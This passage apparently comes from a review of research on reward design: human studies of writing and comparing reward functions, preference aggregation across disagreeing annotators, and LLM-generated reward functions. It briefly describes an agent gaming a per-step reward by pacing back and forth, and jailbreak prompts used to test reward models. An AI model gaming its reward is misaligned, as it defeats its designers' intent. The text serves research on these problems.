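The researchers also trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved on the pandemic and traffic tasks. On the insulin task it eventually got worse, much as it did with candidate A once the agent could find p3. The researchers recommend training the final agent for about as long as the agents the designer judged were trained.

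## How well do people judge rival objectives?

The original experiments on comparing reward functions used simulated designers, so they could not test the premise that people judge objectives better than they write them. Other researchers have since tested parts of that premise, often in small studies. Most of these studies gave participants a standard to judge by, which makes mistakes easy to count but does not show how well people judge by their own aims.

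### Writing and reading reward functions

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways of telling a robot what to do. A *goal* is a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as where a suitcase should be. A reward function in this study was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact held. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of three simulated tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each task, they wrote a goal and a reward function meant to produce the behaviour in the video. The researchers then ran two variants of the study.

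| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts and not for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. A reward function can give points for such steps without ruling out the right ending. The scoring also favoured reward functions, because one that allowed other behaviours besides the intended one still counted as correct, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Without these cases, the share of correct reward functions in the original version falls to 38%.

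Participants took about 80% longer to write reward functions than goals. They rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for reward functions and 9.4 for goals, and 87% found goals easier to specify.

In the reverse task, another 15 people saw a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, when guessing would have scored 33%. So people can sometimes predict behaviour from the text of a reward function. But each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, nothing depended on chance, and participants could find the answer by ruling out two videos. The 91% for reading is not directly comparable with the 47% for writing, because a guess is far more likely to succeed with three options than when filling in a table. Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary.

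Experts have trouble writing reward functions too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) watched experts repeatedly adjust a reward function and train an agent on it. They found that experts *overfit* their reward functions to the learning algorithm they were using, so a function tuned for one algorithm could do badly with another. A designer who compares two reward functions by training an agent on each has the same problem, because she sees the combined effect of the reward function and the algorithm.

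The experts also tended to score each step by how good it looked on its own, although an agent maximises the total score. Suppose a robot gets one point for each step towards a door and none for each step away. Each score looks reasonable, but the robot can get more points by walking back and forth than by going through the door. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, cite the study by Booth and colleagues as evidence that tuning even four weights is surprisingly difficult.

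### Measuring agreement with a person's preferences

It is also possible to check a reward function before training an agent on it. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well a reward function agrees with a person who has compared pairs of trajectories. For each pair, we compute the total reward of both trajectories and see which is higher. The coefficient is then

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)),

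where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, it is simply the share of pairs the reward function gets right minus the share it gets wrong.

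For example, of the three flights in her original list, Alice ranks the $7 flight first, the $8 flight second and the $6 flight last. Candidates A, B and C are the reward functions she compared at the start. A new candidate, D, ignores price and subtracts one point for a stop and one for an overnight leg.

| Candidate | Its ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Ties | Coefficient | Flight the agent buys |
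|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8, $7, $6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | $8 |
| B | $7, $6, $8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | $7 |
| C | $7, $8, $6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $7 |
| D | $7 and $8 tied, then $6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | $7 or $8 |

D's coefficient is 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82. This is well above B's, although an agent using B always buys Alice's favourite flight and an agent using D may not. A and B have the same coefficient, but A costs her $3 on this list and B costs her nothing. This happens because the coefficient counts every pair equally, whether a mistake affects the best option or the worst, and whether it costs a dollar or a thousand. Equal weighting makes the coefficient more useful when the agent will later face other lists. The coefficient also depends on which trajectories the person compared, so it doesn't reflect a fault that none of them exposes.

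*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the coefficient and tested it on reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between two complete reward functions for a small environment. They chose better when they could see the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues then gave practitioners the harder task of tuning a reward function themselves.

Their task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Its reward function has eight weights on very different scales. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, watched 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the expert's preferences. All eleven saw the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change.

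The researchers trained agents on each person's final reward function. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). The group that saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The task was still hard work, since they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the control group.

The size of this benefit is very uncertain because so few people took part. The control group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is only possible among five people if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. A second person with that much success would have doubled the group's average. The control group could have worked out the coefficient for the clips by counting, so the benefit seems to have come from having a single number to improve.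 But everyone was trying to match someone else's preferences, so the study doesn't show whether the coefficient helps designers express their own.

### Comparing metrics, fairness rules and policies

A method for recovering someone's metric is easy to check when the judge is simulated, because the true weights are known. Hiranandani's thesis includes a preliminary study in which real users answered questions about classifiers. Such a study can show that people can answer the questions, but it can't directly measure the error in the recovered weights, because nobody knows a person's true weights. The best available test is whether the recovered metric predicts that person's answers to new questions, though a wide range of weights may pass it.

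Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, used comparisons to find out which definition of fairness best matches people's choices. They asked each participant a short series of questions, choosing each question based on the earlier answers to help tell the definitions apart. In both scenarios they tested, one about crime and one about skin cancer, the best match was *demographic parity*, which requires a classifier to give a positive prediction to the same share of each group. The result held even when the researchers explained the more complicated definitions.

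They found this surprising, and an example shows why. Suppose that 10 of 100 people in one group have cancer and 30 of 100 in another. A perfect classifier would diagnose 10 and 30 people, which violates demographic parity. A classifier that diagnosed 20 people in each group would satisfy it, but would miss at least 10 cancers in the second group and raise at least 10 false alarms in the first. People whose choices fit demographic parity might not accept these errors. The method matches each person to the closest definition on its list, even if their own idea of fairness is not on it.

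In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, a COVID-19 study with online workers, Johnston and colleagues tested whether the advantage of worst-case questions, which earlier work had found in simulation, would hold with real people. Answers to these questions led to better recommendations than answers to random questions. This is some of the most direct evidence that choosing questions carefully is worthwhile with human judges. It is weaker evidence of how clinicians would answer, or how anyone would answer if real patients depended on it.

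### False beliefs about the agent

Someone can know exactly what she wants and still choose the wrong objective because she is mistaken about what the agent will do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer confuses the two. She rewards the agent for pressing the switch she thinks is safe, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. If offered a reward function that led to the safe state, she would reject it.

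Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no reward function that is right in both the designer's picture of the world and the real world. Their example requires the reward to depend on which switch the agent presses, so a designer who could reward the safe state itself would avoid the problem. But the example does show a weakness in inverse reward design, which misinterprets what a designer wants if she expected her reward function to produce different behaviour in the training environment than it does.

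Their algorithm uses the designer's reward function and her mistaken beliefs about the environment to work out what she expected. It finds the places that every optimal policy would visit if those beliefs were true, and the places that none would visit. She may have wanted the agent to reach the former and avoid the latter. The algorithm looks for a plan that does both in the real environment, and if there is none, it asks her about the places that cause the conflict.

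On simulated grids with up to 144 squares, this took at most about 14 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, usually violated at least one of the designer's expectations. The users were simulated, and the algorithm had to know what the designer falsely believed, which is hard to learn from a real person.

Watching the agent's behaviour would correct the designer's mistake about the switches, but not every false belief, because a clip ends before all the consequences have appeared. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a judge who assumes perfect driving will prefer it.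 If the trained car is less reliable than the judge assumed, it may go over the edge.

To find out whether such beliefs affect people's choices, the researchers showed participants 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving and the other showed more caution. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded 113 through quality checks, and analysed 46 from each group.

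People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

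A crash might remind people that driving is dangerous without changing what they believe about this car. To test this, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car needed to learn. A language model rated how safe each answer made the car sound, and the ratings were lower among people who had seen the crashes. This supports the explanation that the crashes changed beliefs about the car, though general nervousness about driving could also affect such answers.

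They then simulated judges with different beliefs about how often an agent moves at random while crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, correct beliefs led to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 when the judge expected random moves 10% of the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, correct beliefs led to a score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the judge expected no random moves. Correct beliefs led to the best score at three of the four rates of random moves tested. The exception was the 10% rate, where the score was better when the judge believed that the agent never moved at random.

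Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges clips of the current agent's behaviour before asking for their preferences. The clips have to be representative, because a company that showed only its car's best drives could get approval for risky behaviour, which the researchers regard as manipulation.

### Training people to fit the model

When people's answers don't fit the response model, researchers usually change the model, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes attempts to change the answers. Its experiments tried to get people to judge a delivery van's short paths on a grid by either summed reward or regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best available behaviour. One experiment showed people the relevant number beside each path, another taught them to calculate it and had them practise with feedback, and a third changed only the wording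 of the question.

| Intervention | People per condition | Moved choices towards summed reward? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use summed reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to use regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The effects of wording are hard to predict. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path left the van. Instead, their answers moved significantly towards regret, which measures the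 quality of the decision rather than how it happened to turn out.

Training in regret may have failed to carry over to a new task because it was tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. The training also had less room to improve people's choices, since untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted summed reward.

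Better agreement with the response model usually led to better learned reward functions. But when people were trained to use summed reward and then judged paths in the same task, their answers led to worse learned reward functions than untrained people's answers did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explains that comparisons of summed reward may not determine the objective.

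These interventions are meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The experiments can't show that this works, because the researchers taught everyone what each event on the grid was worth. The participants were applying that reward function, so they had no aims of their own for the training to alter. A designer with a half-formed objective does have aims that an intervention could alter. If someone asks Alice which of two flights is the better decision, she may think mainly about money. If they ask which she prefers, she may remember how tired she was after her last red-eye. The two questions could then yield different penalties for overnight flights, and it isn't obvious which penalty is right.

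The objection is stronger if people work out their preferences while answering. Dandekar and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that they do, and that the result can depend on the order of the options, an irrelevant extra option or a number they see first. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites findings that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they think it should follow. For them, "which do you prefer?" and "which should the system prefer?" are different questions. We can at least check how much the wording matters by asking some questions both ways and comparing the objectives we infer.

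### Groups instead of pairs

Comparing two options at a time is simple but slow. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that displays all of an agent's recent behaviours in a ring, with similar ones next to each other. The judge selects two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong, and decides which group is better. The program turns this answer into several preferences between pairs, using every clip at least once. For example, comparing a group of five with a group of three produces five pairs.

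Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each. They trained a simulated one-legged robot and were told to favour movement to the right, with height as a tiebreaker.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Ease of use | Rated higher | Rated lower |
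| Usefulness and efficiency | Rated lower | Rated higher |

The group interface also produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time. That figure overstates how much faster people judged, because one answer about two groups counts as several preferences. Those preferences also aren't independent, since one careless answer can make all of them wrong. Groups led to the better robot in seven of the ten cases, but the difference in the robots' scores was not statistically significant. One participant, whose results were among the best with either interface, found comparing pairs quicker and less mentally demanding.

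Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69% improvement in trained agents' performance, but this comes from a simulation in which the judge selected groups by looking at the true rewards. When they limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups selected by an algorithm did worse than pairs. Groups selected by the simulated judge did somewhat better than pairs, but not significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting more preferences per answer and from letting a knowledgeable judge decide what to compare.

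### Limits instead of pairs

Experts can sometimes state part of their objective directly. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A clinician may want the radiation to cover more than 95% of the tumour and insist on at least 90%. She may also want the bladder dose to stay below 513 centigrays and refuse any plan that reaches 601. The targets are *soft bounds* and the strict limits are *hard bounds*.

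With fixed weights in a weighted sum, enough extra tumour coverage would justify any dose to the bladder, so a clinician who would never accept doses above some limit needs a hard bound to express it. She can state that limit in one sentence, but it might take many pairwise comparisons to discover.

In Chen and colleagues' method, the clinician starts with rough bounds and sees a few plans that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that any plan better in one respect is worse in another. She then changes one bound, and the program updates its estimates of her bounds and of how she weighs the aims. It also searches for good plans just outside her bounds, so that she can see whether she has missed anything. The researchers tested the method on three real patient cases and in a study where people chose magazine cover images. They report that it significantly improved efficiency and people's confidence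 in their decisions. Confidence matters to a clinician who has to commit to a plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan is right.

When she moves a bound, the program assumes she is most interested in the plans closest to the new bound and ranks the plans on the screen accordingly. If she raises the minimum coverage from 90% to 93%, the program infers that a plan with 93% coverage interests her more than one with 97%, but she may only have meant to exclude plans below 93%.

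Bounds also make it easy to see that people's stated preferences change during questioning. A clinician might begin by asking for 95% coverage, notice that every such plan comes close to the bladder limit, and lower her target to 91%. Chen and colleagues treat each stated bound as an imprecise reading of one fixed ideal. If both readings count equally, the estimate will be about 93%. Averaging makes sense if she was imprecise both times, but if she changed her mind because of the plans she saw, the program should give much more weight to the 91%.

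## What if several people compare the rules and disagree?

Averaging a clinician's two stated bounds treats the difference between them as imprecision, and methods that learn from many people usually treat disagreement the same way. They pool everyone's answers and fit one reward function, as if a single person had given all the answers and made some mistakes. But people who disagree may each be answering correctly by their own objectives. In that case, the fitted function is a compromise between those objectives that depends on the fitting procedure.

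Suppose five people compare three candidate rules. Three of them rank the rules A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Everyone compares every pair and makes no mistakes. The last column shows what the Bradley–Terry model predicts when fitted to the pooled answers.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Predicted share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 42% |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 78% |
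| B and C | 5 | 0 | 82% |

A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. These totals are also the rules' Borda scores, with two points for each first place and one for each second place. The Bradley–Terry model ranks the rules by total wins here, so B comes first. It predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although three of the five people prefer A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. With hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, which is each option's average chance of winning a comparison. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any option any score, and a small penalty on extreme scores.

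Real projects often fail to meet the second condition. If nobody had compared B with C, the pooled answers would put A first. Actively selecting questions can therefore change whose preferences prevail, even if every answer is honest.

### The case for A and the case for B

A majority prefers A to each of the other rules. B's victory also depends on C being on the list. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two, and it seems odd that a rule nobody wants should decide the result.

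The case for B is that it is nobody's worst rule, whereas A is the worst for two people. The strength of this case depends on how much the majority would lose under B. Suppose each person's best rule is worth 1 to her and her worst is worth 0, and B is worth x to each of the three who prefer A. The group's total is then 3 under A and 3x + 2 under B, so B's is higher if x is above 1/3. B scores higher on egalitarian and Nash welfare, both from the power-mean family, for any x above zero. C has no comparable case, because all five people prefer B to it.

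The answers do not reveal x. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that Borda can produce a different order even when the majority agrees with the average-utility order on every pair. For example, if x is 0.1, A has both the highest average utility and majority support among the five people, but Borda still selects B.

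Borda can also err in the opposite direction, by giving too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. An answer that mentions the grant gains users 3.2 points on average, but loses 80% of comparisons with an answer that leaves it out. Borda and average utility agree when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The distributions differ here because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other advice.

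Siththaranjan and colleagues can detect such disagreement by learning a distribution of values for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which people had judged half of the chatbot answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they did not tell the model which half was which. They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of their method reduced this to 13% by judging each answer by the low end of its distribution. Detecting disagreement was not enough by itself, since the same version did worse than the standard model, at 32%, when it did not use the low end.

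### Requirements that pooling can fail

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge methods by axioms, as theorists do with voting rules. Their two main axioms are:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the learned reward must rank it higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and some reward function of the allowed kind can produce it, the learned reward must produce it.

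The majority's preferences among the five people form the ranking A, B, C, but Borda returns B, A, C, so it violates the second axiom. Borda always satisfies the first axiom when a model can score each option freely. But Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is linear in fixed features, minimising any of a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate both axioms.

A fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference. The example below adapts their proof to five people. It uses new weights because *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies a correctable error in the original ones. Each option has two features. Three people give them weights of 1 and 3, and two people give them weights of −1 and 0. The data also include near-copies of X and Y, each with its first feature lower by 0.01.

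| Option | Features | Value to the three | Value to the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Y | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.28 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, but for different reasons. The three like its second feature, and the two like its lower first feature. The fitted weights, about 0.27 and 0.01, are a compromise on the pairs the groups dispute, and they rank Z′ below Z. This mistake adds almost nothing to the loss because Z and Z′ are almost identical.

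Ge and colleagues propose an alternative called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority. The method fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the option with the highest score among those that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The method satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an option first if a majority does, and never demotes a winner because someone has moved it up their ranking. For the five people, it gives the ranking A, B, C.

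The method assumes that some linear reward fits each person's own ranking. It also violates *separability*, which requires two groups that separately arrive at the same collective ranking to keep it when they combine. Ge and colleagues present their results as a way to compare methods and do not claim that their own method trains better models.

Two replies from 2026 examine whether ordinary training can be repaired. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They argue that Pareto optimality, the requirement to respect every unanimous preference, matters more in this setting because a few principles may well agree on a comparison, while a large crowd rarely will. More flexible reward models do not rule out violations, which remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree,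 and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters are bounded. Better data can prevent violations in an idealised case. A linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the differences between compared options point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, and at least two voters differ.

Majority consistency can still fail in that idealised case, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. If 51% of people hold one set of weights and 49% hold another, majority consistency requires the learned reward to follow the first set completely. A shift of two percentage points would reverse the result, and a designer might prefer a reward somewhere between the two.

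Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow a small correction to each option's score and measure how large the corrections must be for a linear reward to satisfy the axioms. They then keep only the linear part, because the corrections can't be calculated for new options. They tested the method on elections in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. With 500 elections per trial, their linear reward reversed 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences it was meant to respect, compared with 17.5% for the Bradley–Terry fit. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from following majorities more closely, which is an improvement only if you think majorities should prevail. Both rewards were fitted to these same preferences, so the figures do not show how well either predicts new ones.

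### Keeping track of who answered

Another approach is to learn a separate reward function for each person or group, then combine them with an explicit welfare function. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where half the population values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pooled comparison is a tie, so a single reward function cannot identify the middle option as a compromise. With a separate reward function for each group, Nash and egalitarian welfare both select the middle option, while utilitarian welfare ranks all three options equally because their totals are the same.

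Zhong and colleagues' method shares statistical information across groups, since different people's rewards may depend on a few common factors. It also chooses policies cautiously where there is little data. They prove bounds on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one, as measured by the chosen welfare function.

Keeping the groups separate makes the choice of welfare function visible, but it does not make people's utilities comparable. Using the same β for everyone makes consistent answers look like strong preferences, so someone who answers carefully gets more influence than someone who cares just as much but makes more mistakes.

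### Letting participants judge the rules

In the food-donation project *WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019), stakeholders chose between models of how they would allocate donations, so each acted as the designer of her own objective. According to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), each stakeholder's model then ranked the options, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count. The data for Pardeshi and colleagues' test came from the project's models of 18 stakeholders.

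*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI among projects suggesting that people trust a system more when they understand how and why it uses data. That trust is useful, but it doesn't show that a model represents someone accurately. Even when each person has chosen a good model of themselves, the group still has to decide how to combine the models. The five people could each be satisfied with their own model and still disagree about using Borda.

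In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to compare values. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

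A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account. If she gave a slogan, it asked about choices she had made and what she had paid attention to. It then listed those considerations on a card she could edit. For example, one card was about helping a person make her own choice without imposing an agenda. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

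Participants then read three stories written by GPT-4, each about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A person counted as wiser if the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else important. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values, 100 arrows and one small cycle. The researchers ignored the cycle's arrows when ranking the values.

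They ranked values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives more weight to support from well-supported values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more answers came in, it rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret this as expertise rising in the ranking without anyone choosing the experts in advance. The evidence is thin because it covers only one value on one question.

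In the follow-up survey, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for other participants. These answers concern the process, since the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph and participants could not judge how one would behave.

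The judgments of wisdom are harder to interpret. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so agreement may partly reflect how convincing the story was. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing other participants a story about the reverse change would help measure this effect.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) contrasts the moral graph with voting, because the graph does not treat values as competing preferences. The graph changes the question people answer, but it still needs an aggregation rule. A majority decides each arrow, and PageRank combines the arrows into a ranking. If the five people had judged A, B and C this way and given the same answers, the arrows would run from C to B and from both to A, and A would come first.

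### Reasons to answer dishonestly

Like the committee's voters, some of the five people can gain by misreporting if they know how their answers will be combined. The three who prefer A can defeat B under Borda by claiming to like B least. The other two can change their own answers in response.

| The three report | The two report | Points for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 6, 7, 2 | B |
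| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | 6, 4, 5 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 6, 2, 7 | C |

In the last row, the two people avoid A, their worst rule, by moving C to the top. The group ends up with C, although all five prefer B to C. A reward model fitted to these answers would rank C highest, and the answers would not show that anyone had misreported.

Other voting rules do not remove the problem. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that choose a single winner from three or more options without using chance. Under such a rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting unless one person dictates the result or some option can never win. Welfare functions are vulnerable too. Zhong and colleagues assume honest answers, and they cite later work by Kleine Buening and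 colleagues (2025) showing that people can gain by misreporting under methods like the ones Zhong and colleagues use.

If the group picks one person at random and adopts her favourite, nobody gains by lying. The five people would get A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Brandt and colleagues cite a proof by Gibbard that, under a standard way of comparing lotteries, no other voting method removes the incentive to lie while treating voters equally and giving every option a chance to win. But this method, called random dictatorship, never produces a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as the middle option in Zhong and colleagues' example.

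It is easier to get honest answers when the candidates can be placed along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. Say five doctors must agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20. If the hospital uses the median, which is 4, the last doctor gains nothing by claiming 100. If it uses the average, claiming 100 raises the result from 7 to 23.

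### Which rule should choose the rule?

The five people could vote on whether to use Borda, but they would need a rule for that vote, and then perhaps a rule for choosing that rule. Barberà and Jackson offer a way to stop this regress in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). They call a voting rule *self-stable* if no alternative would defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself.

The test gives a clear answer here if the group considers only Borda and pairwise majority, and cares only about the present decision. Borda leads to B and pairwise majority leads to A, so the three people who prefer A want pairwise majority and the two who prefer B want Borda. With only two options, Borda is the same as a majority vote. A group using Borda would therefore vote three to two to replace it with pairwise majority, while a group already using pairwise majority would keep it.

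Self-stability does not make a rule fair. Pairwise majority stays in place because the people it favours are numerous enough to keep it. If changing the rule required unanimous consent, the group would keep whichever of the two rules it started with. People might also vote differently if they were choosing a rule for many future decisions and did not know which side they would be on.

The result also depends on who votes and how much weight each person gets. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given. A company that pools its annotators' answers determines both when it chooses whom to hire and how many questions each person answers. If the group had included two more people who ranked the rules B, C, A, Borda and pairwise majority would both have chosen B.

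## What changes when a language model writes the candidate rules?

People who compare rules can choose only among rules that someone has written. Alice's candidates were weighted sums of price, stops and night flights, so her answers could reveal her dislike of night flights only because someone had put that feature on the list. A language model can write candidates without such a list. It takes a description of the task and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions as short programs. An agent trains on each one, and a person compares videos of the results. The language model then writes a new batch, using the functions that produced the best and worst behaviour as examples.

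This loop grew out of *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which needed no human judge. *Eureka* had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round for five rounds, and used a fixed task score, such as running speed, to pick the best of each batch. The resulting reward functions beat ones written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. A few led to much better performance even though they tended to give high rewards where the expert's function gave low ones, so an expert reading their code might well have rejected them.

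Some aims, such as running with a natural gait, are hard to express as a score, so Ma and colleagues used written comments instead. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward function and the researchers described in everyday language what was wrong with the resulting behaviour. Twenty students then compared videos of two running humanoids, one trained on a reward function developed through these comments and the other on the best reward function from the original method. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a little slower. The students compared only the final results, after a search in which the researchers criticised one candidate at a time.

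### Searches guided by human choices

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) use human comparisons to guide the whole search in *REvolve*, which they tested on simulated driving, humanoid running and a robot hand opening a door. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per generation. Ten people then each compared 20 pairs of videos and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work. That makes 200 comparisons per generation, or about 1,400 over a seven-generation search.

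An Elo system, the kind used to rate chess players, turned the comparisons into scores for the reward functions, not for possible intended objectives. Elo is the exponential response model on another scale, where every candidate starts at 1,500 and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred. GPT-4 then changed one part of a high-scoring function or combined parts of two. The search kept each new function that scored at least as well as the average of its group, because keeping only the winner can cause a search to get stuck early.

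New judges compared the final agents. In the driving task, REvolve's agent scored 1,575, close to a human driver's 1,586. REvolve guided by a hand-written score instead of human feedback reached 1,529, Eureka with human feedback reached 1,499, and an expert's reward function reached 1,397. These scores imply that judges would prefer REvolve's driving to Eureka's about 61% of the time. Across the three tasks, REvolve with human feedback had an expected win rate of 57% to 60% against the version without it. These results come from only two random seeds because training one generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

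The best driving reward was less useful in heavier traffic. New agents trained with it in those conditions lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 99 for Eureka's reward and 71 for the expert's. A human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agent's vision system failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the result is due more to the agent's limits than to the reward function's.

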